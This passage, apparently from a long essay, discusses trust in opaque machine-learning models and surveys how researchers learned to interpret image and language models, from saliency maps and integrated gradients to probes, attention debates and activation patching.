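Shen drops the extra factor and treats trust as a prediction of behaviour. On this view a model is a tool, a function that returns the same output whenever it receives the same input (if the input includes any random numbers it uses). Shen takes over the contract from Jacovi and colleagues and gives it three parts:

- a distribution of inputs, such as chest X-rays from next year's patients;
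- one or more tasks, each a computable measure of the model's behaviour on those inputs, such as its error rate or the difference in error rates between men and women;
- a rule that turns the results into 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The trustworthiness score is then

P(success on the contract | evidence about behaviour)

Trust is a person's estimate of a model's trustworthiness, and two people with different evidence can reasonably give the same model different scores. Shen calls the evidence "behaviour certificates". Each certificate pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion it supports, and people can grade it from 1 to 5 for correctness, relevance to the contract and ease of understanding. A mathematical proof about a model's architecture might earn a 5 for correctness but only a 1 or 2 for relevance. A certificate is faulty if it uses a model's good score at one hospital as proof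 of its performance at another.

Shen then describes a ladder of access to a model:

| Level | Access | Questions a person can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know that the model exists | None |
| 1 | Knows of the model but can run it only to a limited extent | What do its inputs and outputs look like? |
| 2 | Can run it at will but cannot see inside | How does it perform on any task and data? |
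| 3 | Can run it at will and understand its inner workings | What has it learned, and how does it decide? |

The main claim is that level 2 is sufficient for evaluating trust, so interpretability is not necessary. The proof is that evaluating trust means estimating or inferring the score, and level 2 provides the ability to run the model on any task or data, which is enough to do this.

But "evaluate" could mean two things here. If it means arriving at some probability of success, level 2 is certainly enough, but so is much less, since someone who has seen three outputs can also name a probability. Shen accepts that any certificate permits an assessment, including one that comes only from reading the model, so interpretability would also be sufficient in this weak sense. If "evaluate" means gathering enough evidence to make reliance reasonable, the proof fails, because being allowed to run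 a model on any input does not provide the inputs the contract covers. For example, a hospital can run its network on every X-ray it owns, but it has no X-rays from patients in the next pandemic.

Shen recognizes that contracts differ in whether testers can sample the cases they cover. If testers can draw plenty of cases from the contract's distribution, they can *estimate* the model's success directly, which is the best evidence there is. But to be 95% confident that a model fails at most once in a million cases, they need about three million independent cases without a failure. If they cannot sample from the distribution before deployment, they have to *infer* the model's success from its behaviour on other data.

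A small calculation shows what running the model can and cannot contribute to this inference. Suppose a network has passed its test and a tester gives it a 50% chance of reading the lungs, in which case it will succeed at a new hospital. Otherwise it uses exactly one of 20 artefacts in the images, each equally likely, and will fail there. She alters ten of the artefacts one at a time, and the output never changes. If a shortcut existed, she had a 10 in 20 chance of missing it, so the score is now

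0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 10/20) = 2/3

Ten more experiments without a change would raise it to 1, but only because the example supplies a complete list of artefacts. No such list exists for real X-rays. Even with unlimited freedom to run the model, people cannot test for an artefact that nobody has thought of, but a faithful attribution map could point to it.

Shen grants much of this. He writes that interpretability needs little or no data, since a person who understands a model can imagine the inputs on which it would go wrong. It also helps when a contract is vague, because someone may see that a model is unfair before she can say which definition of fairness it violates. It is especially good at producing *negative* certificates. A person who learns that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon can predict that it will probably fail on sauce without one. Positive certificates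 are harder to obtain this way. Shen holds that even dozens of findings that a model has learned the right things would not replace a test of whether it works.

This asymmetry seems right, and it fits the unsampled contract well. When nobody can test a model on the cases that matter, a reason to expect failure is useful even if no finding could guarantee success.

The claim that running a model is *necessary* also has limits. The text restricts it to "many real problems", although the title does not. A person can work out what a network of nine numbers does from its equations, but reading the equations of a complicated system is a poor substitute for testing it. Programmers test code they understand, and doctors want trials of a drug even if the theory behind it is convincing.

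Levels 2 and 3 are also closer together than the ranking suggests. Durán and Pozzi describe a method called QII, which measures how much each input, or group of inputs, influences a model's output. In one example, a model classified a man as having a low income despite his large capital gains. QII attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, although the fact that he came from Vietnam might have raised a suspicion of discrimination. A person with level 2 access can find this out by varying the inputs and measuring how the output changes, without reading the model's parameters, and so can answer part of a level 3 question. Shen reasonably counts such answers as level 3 insight only if they are faithful to the model, but this means that some of what others call interpretability is already available to anyone who can run the black box at will.

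### Replacing the black box

Cynthia Rudin rejects the choice between trusting a black box and explaining it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she recommends models that are interpretable by design when the stakes are high. Her concern is whether people can check what they rely on, and she doesn't appeal to goodwill or any other special notion of trust. Post hoc explanations "must be wrong", as Shen quotes her, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, and people could use it instead. Someone using an explanation that is right in most cases can't be sure it is right in the case at hand.

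Rudin denies that readable models are generally less accurate than complicated ones. When the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests, simple and complicated methods often perform about equally well. A few if-else rules about age, sex and criminal history predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. Rudin also argues that many data sets allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that such a large and varied set is likely to include at least one that people can read.

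If someone has found a readable model that performs at least as well as the black box, using the black box is hard to defend. Baron and Shen have no reason to prefer the opaque model, and von Eschenbach has a reason to avoid it. But the argument that a readable model is likely to exist does not guarantee one for a given problem, and finding it may take expert knowledge and a great deal of computation.

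Rudin's case has the least support when the data are images, sound or language. Unlike a person's age, a single pixel or one measurement of a sound wave means almost nothing on its own, and a word's meaning can change with the sentence around it. A model for such data has to construct its own features from the raw input, and people find these learned features hard to interpret. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that classify a bird, for example, by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. A person can follow the comparison, but the network still uses learned features to decide which parts are similar.

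Shen observed in 2022 that transparent models had not achieved the best performance in many important applications, citing work on large language models and biological images. If a black box meets the contract more often than any transparent model, it is more trustworthy in Shen's sense. Rudin's argument therefore has to be tested for each kind of data by building a transparent model and comparing it with the black box.

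### Evidence and entitlement

Von Eschenbach and Baron agree more than their conclusions suggest. Baron accepts that trust in someone's goodwill requires knowing why she acts. Von Eschenbach accepts that an opaque network can be reliable, and he does not forbid its use. For both, the fuller kind of trust is trust in people. In von Eschenbach's example, a patient trusts her doctor, who trusts a technician, and the network is one part of the system they work in. Much of the dispute would disappear if both writers used "reliance" for counting on a network to perform well and "trust" for the fuller attitude toward people.

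Koskinen (2023) argues that science manages scientists' dependence on one another through trust between responsible agents. AI tools are not such agents, so scientists can only rely on them, and because the tools are opaque, they do so blindly. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that developers can take responsibility for an opaque system's processing and that explanation methods can supply reasons publicly. He adds that all empirical science draws uncertain conclusions, even when no AI is involved. This last point is true, but it answers only someone who demands certainty. Koskinen is asking who can account for a result, and a scientist can explain how she reached a conclusion even if she is uncertain of it.

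Duede denies that a record of correct outputs is enough evidence by itself to justify trusting a system, while Baron thinks it can be. There may be no general answer. Such a record is stronger evidence when the conditions of use stay close to those of the test and errors come to light quickly, as they do with recipes.

The other disagreement is about what people are entitled to, and better tests would not settle it. Baron himself gives the example of a citizen who is told by the Australian government that she owes a large welfare debt. If the only explanation is that an AI system worked it out, she has nothing to challenge, even if the sum is correct. But she may not need an explanation of the model. *Justifiability and AI* distinguishes the reasons that move someone to act from the reasons that count in favour of the act, and defends justifiability as a goal separate from explanation. An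 official could justify the debt from the citizen's payments and the rules without knowing why a network picked out her file. Buijsman likewise holds that people must be able to explain the decision rather than the system, and that an opaque system can support an explainable decision.

Trusting a system that cannot be explained works when somebody can check its results independently. A parole board cannot check a prediction about whether a prisoner will commit another crime. If it decides by a network's score alone, the only reason it can give him is that the network is usually right, and people disagree about whether he is owed more than that.

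## How researchers learned to interpret image models

Attribution maps revealed the source tag in the horse pictures and the side markers on the chest X-rays. Researchers developed most of the methods for making these maps between 2013 and 2017, while working on networks that classify photographs. From 2018 they tested the maps more strictly and found that some barely depended on the network they were supposed to explain.

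Photographs suited this work because an attribution map can have the same shape as the picture it explains. A researcher can lay one over the other and see whether the bright area covers a dog or the lawn behind it. Labelled pictures were also plentiful. The ImageNet contest of 2013 supplied about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Research groups also shared their trained networks, so someone with a new method could try it on a well-known network without training one.

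### From activations back to pixels

The classifiers of that period were mostly convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, which are high wherever its pattern occurs. People can view a first-layer filter as an image because its weights correspond to pixels. A third-layer filter works on the second layer's outputs, so its weights don't form a picture.

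Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found a way to display what the deeper filters respond to. They ran a photograph through a trained network, picked one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero and worked backwards to the pixels. Each backward step roughly undoes one operation of the network. For example, pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small region, so the method records where that activation came from and puts it back there. The output is a picture of the structures in the photograph that produced the activation. Zeiler and Fergus made nine such pictures for each filter they examined, from the photographs that activated it most.

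Second-layer filters responded to corners and edges, and third-layer filters to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer filters responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer filters to whole objects such as keyboards. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer filter seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. Pomerleau had needed extensive behavioural testing to discover that his driving network used grass.

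Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to find gaps and artefacts in the first two layers of a leading classifier of the time. They then shrank its first-layer filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4, which made the classifier more accurate.

A reconstruction depends on the photograph as well as the filter, because the recorded positions come from that photograph. It would look somewhat like the photograph whatever the filter had learned. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) criticises visualisation more generally because the people who propose a method usually judge its pictures by eye. Zeiler and Fergus, however, ran an independent check by sliding a grey square across the photograph and measuring what changed. Covering the region shown in the reconstruction made the activation drop sharply. In one photograph,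 covering a Pomeranian's face changed the network's answer to "tennis ball", because there was also a ball in the picture. Later researchers used this occlusion test to judge other methods.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient instead. The gradient of a class's score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. One backward pass, like those used in training, computes the gradient for every pixel, and the map shows its size at each one. Simonyan and colleagues showed that Zeiler and Fergus's procedure is almost the same calculation and differs only in how it treats ReLU.

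"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" (2013) used gradients to map how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect a network's score for a class. The network was trained on labels for whole images, with no information about where the objects were, but the maps still helped locate them. This method had an error rate of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked locations. However, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so a pixel can matter a great deal to the output even when its gradient is zero.

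### Dividing up the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) aims to measure how much each pixel contributed to the score. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the score as a quantity of "relevance" and pass it down through the network, layer by layer, without changing the total. In the basic rule, a unit k with relevance R_k gives each unit i that feeds it the share

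R_k × (a_i × w_ik) / (sum of the same product over all units that feed k)

where a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ik is the weight between the two. Each unit adds up the shares it receives and passes them on, until the relevance reaches the pixels. Pixels with positive relevance count as evidence for the class, and those with negative relevance as evidence against it. In one example with a handwritten 2, the map for the answer "6" was positive in the lower part of the digit, which resembles a 6, and negative along the upper arc, which a 6 does not have.

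In the switch network from the first section, when only x1 is on, the output is 1 and all of it passes back through h1, so x1 receives the full relevance. When both switches are on, h1 contributes 2 and h2 contributes −2, so the rule divides by their sum, which is zero. Bach and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance, or by passing positive and negative contributions down separately. They define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, so the same network and photograph can have several different LRP maps.

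Bach and colleagues tested LRP on a pre-trained network from the open-source package Caffe. They intended the maps to let human experts check a decision "intuitively".

Class activation mapping (CAM) works on networks that average each grid of activations in the last convolutional layer and then score a class by taking a weighted sum of the averages. CAM applies the same weights to the grids themselves and displays their sum, which shows which regions of the image raised the score. Most networks have a different design, and rebuilding one to fit can make it less accurate. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report in *Grad-CAM* that rebuilding VGG-16, a standard network, raised its error by about three percentage points.

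Their own method, Grad-CAM, leaves the network unchanged and calculates the weights from gradients:

weight of grid k = average, over all positions, of the gradient of the class's score with respect to grid k
map = ReLU(sum over k of weight k × grid k)

The final ReLU keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" and "dog" maps each highlight the correct animal, whereas some earlier methods gave almost identical maps for the two.

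Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find a shortcut. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training set without changing its size, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

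Grad-CAM maps are coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells for VGG-16, so they show roughly where the evidence is but not what it consists of. To sharpen them, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied them by the output of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. They also measured how well each method's maps agreed with the occlusion test. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation. This supports their claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful than competing methods, but all three correlations are low on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

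### LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs no access to the network's internals. It divides a photograph into patches, then repeatedly hides a random selection of them and records the network's score. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the patches, to these scores and uses the weights as the attributions. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee developed at about the same time, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It starts with every part of the input absent, adds the parts one by one and records how much the score changes at each step. A part's attribution is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

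*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out problems with both LIME and the Shapley approach. LIME needs a lot of computation for images because they have so many pixels, and its samples may all fall in a region where the score is flat. The Shapley approach treats each pixel as a part, so an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 parts. That is far too many to try every order, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Adding parts one at a time also produces pictures unlike anything in the training data, so the network's scores for them may mean little. Grouping pixels into patches reduces the computation but doesn't show which details inside a patch mattered.

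The alternative that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, integrated gradients, begins with a baseline x′ that stands for "no information", such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and adds up the gradients along the way. For input i of a network F,

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

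One of their examples shows why the path matters. The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. A network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1, but the gradient is 0, because a small change in x has no effect there. A gradient map would therefore give the only input no credit for the output. LIME would do the same if it sampled only between 1.5 and 2.5. On the path from 0 to 2, however, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so

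IG = (2 − 0) × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

which is the whole output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms because they had found no experiment that could distinguish a bad map from a badly behaved network. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient violates this axiom. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks have the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP satisfies implementation invariance and LRP does not.

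Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to inputs with equal roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that every such result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The original paper includes a case where reasonable methods disagree. For min(x1, x2) with x1 = 1, x2 = 3 and both baselines at 0, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is smaller along the whole path and so sets the output. The Shapley method gives each input half, because the output rises only once both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

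The baseline can also mislead. If it is a black image, every black pixel in the photograph has x_i − x′_i = 0 and gets no credit, even if the network relies on those pixels.

A list of credits cannot show how inputs combine, and this more serious limitation remains whichever baseline is chosen. When both switches in the switch network are on, the output is 0, the same as when both are off. With "both off" as the baseline, integrated gradients and the Shapley method each give both switches a credit of 0. These credits satisfy completeness, yet turning off just one switch changes the output to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

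### Maps that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether destroying what a network has learned changes its saliency maps. In their main test, they replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers, then those of the next layer down, and so on until nothing learned remained. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. If the two still look alike, the map cannot be showing much that the network learned. The largest network they tested was Inception v3, a publicly available model already trained on ImageNet.

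| Method | Result of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stayed nearly the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Map stayed nearly the same |
| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | Signs changed at once, but the object's outline stayed visible |

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but for a handwritten digit the guided backpropagation map still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. They compare shuffling the labels to assigning random diagnoses to CT scans. If an explanation stays the same afterwards, it does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

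"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. The edge detector's pictures closely resembled the maps from guided backpropagation. A person checking those maps by eye would approve of them, because an outline of a bird looks like a good reason to answer "bird". Researchers had been drawn to images because people could judge the maps at a glance, but here a glance could not show whether a map explained the network's answer.

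The outlines remained under integrated gradients because the method multiplies by the input. Black pixels have a value of zero, so the map is blank in the background and takes the shape of the digit whatever the weights are.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) extended the criticism to several common variants of LRP, showing that they also ignore a network's later layers. These variants pass only, or mainly, positive relevance downwards, and repeated sharing of positive amounts evens them out. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 30% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, it divides 70 to 30 after one layer and about 50.5 to 49.5 after five. If it all starts on the right, the split after five layers is about 49.5 to 50.5. The starting point represents the class that the map is meant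 to explain, so after five layers the choice of class makes almost no difference. For one photograph, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. LRP's basic rule does not have this problem, and neither does DeepLIFT, a related method that lets positive and negative contributions affect each other.

Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. They showed that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because one set of noise never resembles the next. The gradient maps of ReLU networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well on the test. The researchers also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers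 do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so the lake should stay dark in the maps from before and after randomisation. In an occlusion test, which covered parts of the image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient and integrated gradients.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend on the images. It used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. A photograph of a single bird may have few places to highlight besides the bird.

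These replies show that guided backpropagation maps sometimes depend on what a network has learned, and that a method's score on the randomisation test is a poor measure of its quality. They don't show that the methods that failed the test are reliable. The argument about the lake does not apply when every layer is random, and Adebayo and colleagues found guided backpropagation maps almost unchanged even then. The argument also doesn't explain why a map for "cat" should match a map for "spaniel" in a network whose weights have not been randomised. Occlusion has a different weakness, since covering part of an image may change a network's output merely because the image looks odd.

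The test is still useful for ruling out a map as evidence about a network on a particular kind of image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended it to networks that locate objects, and researchers now use it to check new methods, as in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024).

### Concepts inside the network

Even a faithful attribution map shows only which parts of an image influenced the network's output. The doctor-and-nurse maps highlighted faces, and people had to work out that the network was using gender. Other researchers therefore looked for the concepts that a network's units represent.

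*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a method of the same name that labels units automatically. The method requires images in which people have outlined objects, materials and colours. For each unit, it marks the image regions with the strongest activations and measures their overlap with each outlined concept, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If a unit's marked regions cover 100 cells, lamps cover 80 and the two share 60, they cover 120 cells in total, so the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. A unit counts as a detector for the concept it overlaps most if that overlap passes a set threshold. The method can find only concepts that people have outlined, and a unit labelled "lamp" may respond to other things too.

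Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced at about the same time, let the user choose the concept. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the network and trains a simple linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The direction from "random" to "striped" is the concept vector. The researcher then nudges the activations of zebra photographs in that direction and counts how often the "zebra" score rises. Frequent rises are stronger evidence that the network relies on stripes than the fact that its activations encode them. But the result depends on the examples. If most of the striped pictures show fabric, the vector may partly represent fabric.

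Feature visualisation needs no examples of the concept. Simonyan and colleagues had used an early form of it in 2013 to create a picture of a whole class. They kept the network's weights fixed, started from a blank image I and adjusted its pixels to maximise

(score of the class for I) − λ × (sum of the squared pixel values)

where the second term keeps the pixels from becoming extreme. The resulting pictures showed several aspects of a class at once. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) contrasts this approach, which starts from the unit, with Zeiler and Fergus's, which starts from a photograph. As Barez and colleagues recount, Chris Olah and colleagues published feature visualisation studies from 2017 that argued for meaningful, human-interpretable features inside networks. A synthetic picture shows what activates a unit most, but the unit may respond to quite different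 things in ordinary photographs.

In 2020 Olah and colleagues moved from studying single units to studying the connections between them. They examined InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and argued that its features join into "circuits", small groups of connected units whose weights a person can read as an algorithm. One unit detects cars using input from units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights are positive for windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, and negative for the reverse arrangement. Someone who reads these weights can predict that an upside-down car will activate the unit less, and then test the prediction.

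Integrated gradients cannot show how a network computes its outputs. The method is implementation-invariant, so it gives the same attributions for two networks that always produce the same outputs, even if they compute them differently. A circuit does describe the computation, but researchers had to find and interpret the InceptionV1 circuits largely by hand, a few at a time. Some units also respond to several unrelated things, so a label such as "car detector" may be incomplete.

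### Image models built to be read

Some image models are interpretable by design. The bird classifiers by Rudin's group are prototype models, which add up the similarities between a new picture and the training pictures. A concept-bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct it and see whether the predicted species changes.

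Both designs leave part of the network opaque. People may see no resemblance between two beaks that a prototype model scores as similar. A concept-bottleneck model needs training images labelled for every concept, which are costly to produce. Its concept scores can also carry hidden information. For example, the second stage may use small differences in the "wing colour" score that relate to the species but have nothing to do with colour.

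A more recent design, HiT, adapts the transformer, a type of network that mixes information from all parts of an image. This mixing makes it hard to trace an output to a particular place. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes HiT as interpretable at the level of patches, the small squares into which it divides an image. HiT adds up the patches' contributions, so the map of those contributions comes from the network's own computation. The paper applies Adebayo's randomisation test to these maps. After randomisation, the maps had a low rank correlation with the originals and a somewhat higher Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves.

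Noise would pass that test too, so the result by itself is weak evidence of faithfulness. The design is better evidence, because the network adds up these same patch scores. For a chest X-ray, such a map could show how much the patch with the side marker added to the score for a disease, but not whether the network had used the letter or the shoulder beneath it.

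## How researchers learned to interpret language models

Most of the attribution methods built for photographs also work on text, where they give each word a score instead of producing a map. LIME and SHAP, for example, can hide words instead of patches of an image. But the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. If a review calls a film "not bad", the scores can give credit to both words without showing that "not" reverses "bad". Researchers who studied language therefore turned early to the activations inside the network.

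### Single neurons and probes

A recurrent network processes a text one piece at a time and carries a set of activations forward as its memory. Barez and colleagues trace attempts to interpret this memory to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed the hidden activations of a small recurrent network from word to word. By 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues were inspecting individual hidden units, usually called neurons, and found some that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line.

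In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and a threshold on that neuron alone correctly classified about 92% of a set of film reviews. When the team fixed the neuron at a high value, the network generated positive reviews, and at a low value it generated negative ones. This is better evidence than the correlation that the network used the neuron to represent sentiment, because changing the neuron changed the output.

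Most information in a network does not sit in one convenient neuron. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from many activations at once, while the model itself stays as it is. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a very simple version for a model with three neurons. A researcher runs texts about cats through the model and averages the activations, which come to 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These three numbers define a direction, and a new text whose activations lie far along it is probably about cats. (In practice one also has to compare with texts about other things, since some neurons are active on nearly everything.)

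Between 2016 and 2019 researchers used probes to find a great deal of grammar in language models. A probe is itself a trained model, however, and may have learned the grammar on its own. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which they called a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trained the probe to predict these labels. A language model has no reason to represent them, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which label. They defined

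selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both identified parts of speech about 97% of the time from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy when each word is given a random label, which it can only learn by memorising. The linear probe had a selectivity of about 26 points, and the larger probe had less than 5. The larger probe's 97% is therefore poor evidence about ELMo, because it could have done nearly as well by memorising.

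Even a selective probe shows only that a model encodes a property, and the model may not rely on that property. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested reliance by removing a property from the activations, so that no linear probe could detect it, and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. They found that how easily a probe could detect a property was a poor predictor of how much removing it worsened the model's word predictions.

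### Whether attention explains

Attention seemed to offer an explanation without any probe. An attention layer gives each word i a weight α_i, with all the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of the words' activations:

α_1·h_1 + α_2·h_2 + … + α_n·h_n

The network computes its attention weights itself, and researchers can display them as shading over the sentence. Many did so and took the darkest words as the reason for the output.

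Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed the idea that attention weights explain a model's output in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They trained recurrent networks with one attention layer on tasks such as sorting film reviews and answering questions. The attention weights generally agreed only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the effect of leaving the word out. Keeping the rest of the trained network fixed, they then searched, for each text, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the real ones but left the output almost unchanged. They often found such weights. In a negative film review, the real weights were concentrated on the word "waste", but the network gave practically the same answer when they moved the weight to "was".

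Different weights can produce the same average when two words have the same value. Suppose three words have the values 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and their weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.82, and it stays 0.82 if the first two words exchange weights. Recurrent networks tend to produce such duplicate values because the activations at each word already contain information about its neighbours.

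Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter answered in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, while a real network has to compute all its attention weights with the same parameters. So they trained whole new networks to minimise

(difference from the original's predictions) − λ × (difference from the original's attention)

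where a larger λ rewards more unusual attention. This did produce networks with similar predictions and different attention, though the differences were less extreme than those found one text at a time. They also froze each network's attention weights and gave them to a simpler model that looked at every word separately. The ordinary weights helped this model more than the adversarial ones did, so they held some real information about which words mattered. On some of the tasks, giving every word the same weight did almost no harm, and there Jain and Wallace's result says little, since attention wasn't doing much to begin with.

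The two papers use different standards for explanation. For Wiegreffe and Pinter, it is enough that attention gives people some information about which words matter, and their evidence supports that. Someone who wants to know why a network rejected a particular application needs more. Jain and Wallace's objection still applies in that case, because the attention weights might have been quite different without changing the decision. Attention is even harder to interpret in current language models, which have many attention heads in each of many layers, and the activations at a word's position in an upper layer may contain little information about that word.

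### Reading the layers and swapping activations

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer adds something to the list, and after the last layer the model turns it into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied this last step early, to the list as it stood after each layer of the language model GPT-2:

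scores after layer l = W_U · norm(h_l)

The logit lens takes h_l, the list of numbers after layer l, rescales it as the model does before its own output ("norm"), and applies W_U, the matrix the model uses to produce its scores. "Logit" is the technical name for such a score. The output of the middle layers often already looked like a plausible next word, and the later layers refined it.

The logit lens takes almost no work to build, since every part of it is already in the model. But an early layer may hold information in a form that the final matrix decodes incorrectly, so the lens shows nonsense even though the information is there. The tuned lens, introduced in 2023, adds a small trained correction for each layer. This gives better readings but revives an old concern about probes, that the trained part contributes something of its own. Neither lens shows whether later layers use the information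 it displays.

Activation patching does test use. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, a clean one that produces the right answer and a corrupted one that doesn't, then copies a single activation (or group of activations) from the clean run into the corrupted run and lets the model finish. If s is the score of the right answer,

recovery = (s_patched − s_corrupted) / (s_clean − s_corrupted)

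A recovery near 1 means the copied activations were enough to restore the answer, and a recovery near 0 means they made no difference. Everything else in the corrupted run stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the copied activations.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, stores facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model continues with "Seattle". They added noise to the numbers that represent the name, which made "Seattle" less likely, and then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring certain middle layers at the last token of the name recovered much of the lost probability. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers where restoring worked best were a poor guide to which layers to edit to change the fact, which weakened the case that the model stores the fact there.

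Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a longer mechanism in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others keep attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name. When the team switched off the main copying heads, backup heads took over part of the copying. A head can therefore matter in normal operation and still seem dispensable when someone removes it. This gives some support to Muhumuza and Kalenzi's reading of the chest X-ray network, whose diagnoses changed little when they switched off the suspicious head.

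The switch network illustrates another pitfall. Suppose the clean input is "only x1 on", which gives an output of 1, and the corrupted input is "both on", which gives an output of 0.

| Activations in the corrupted run | h1 | h2 | y | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch h1 from the clean run | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Patch h2 from the clean run | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

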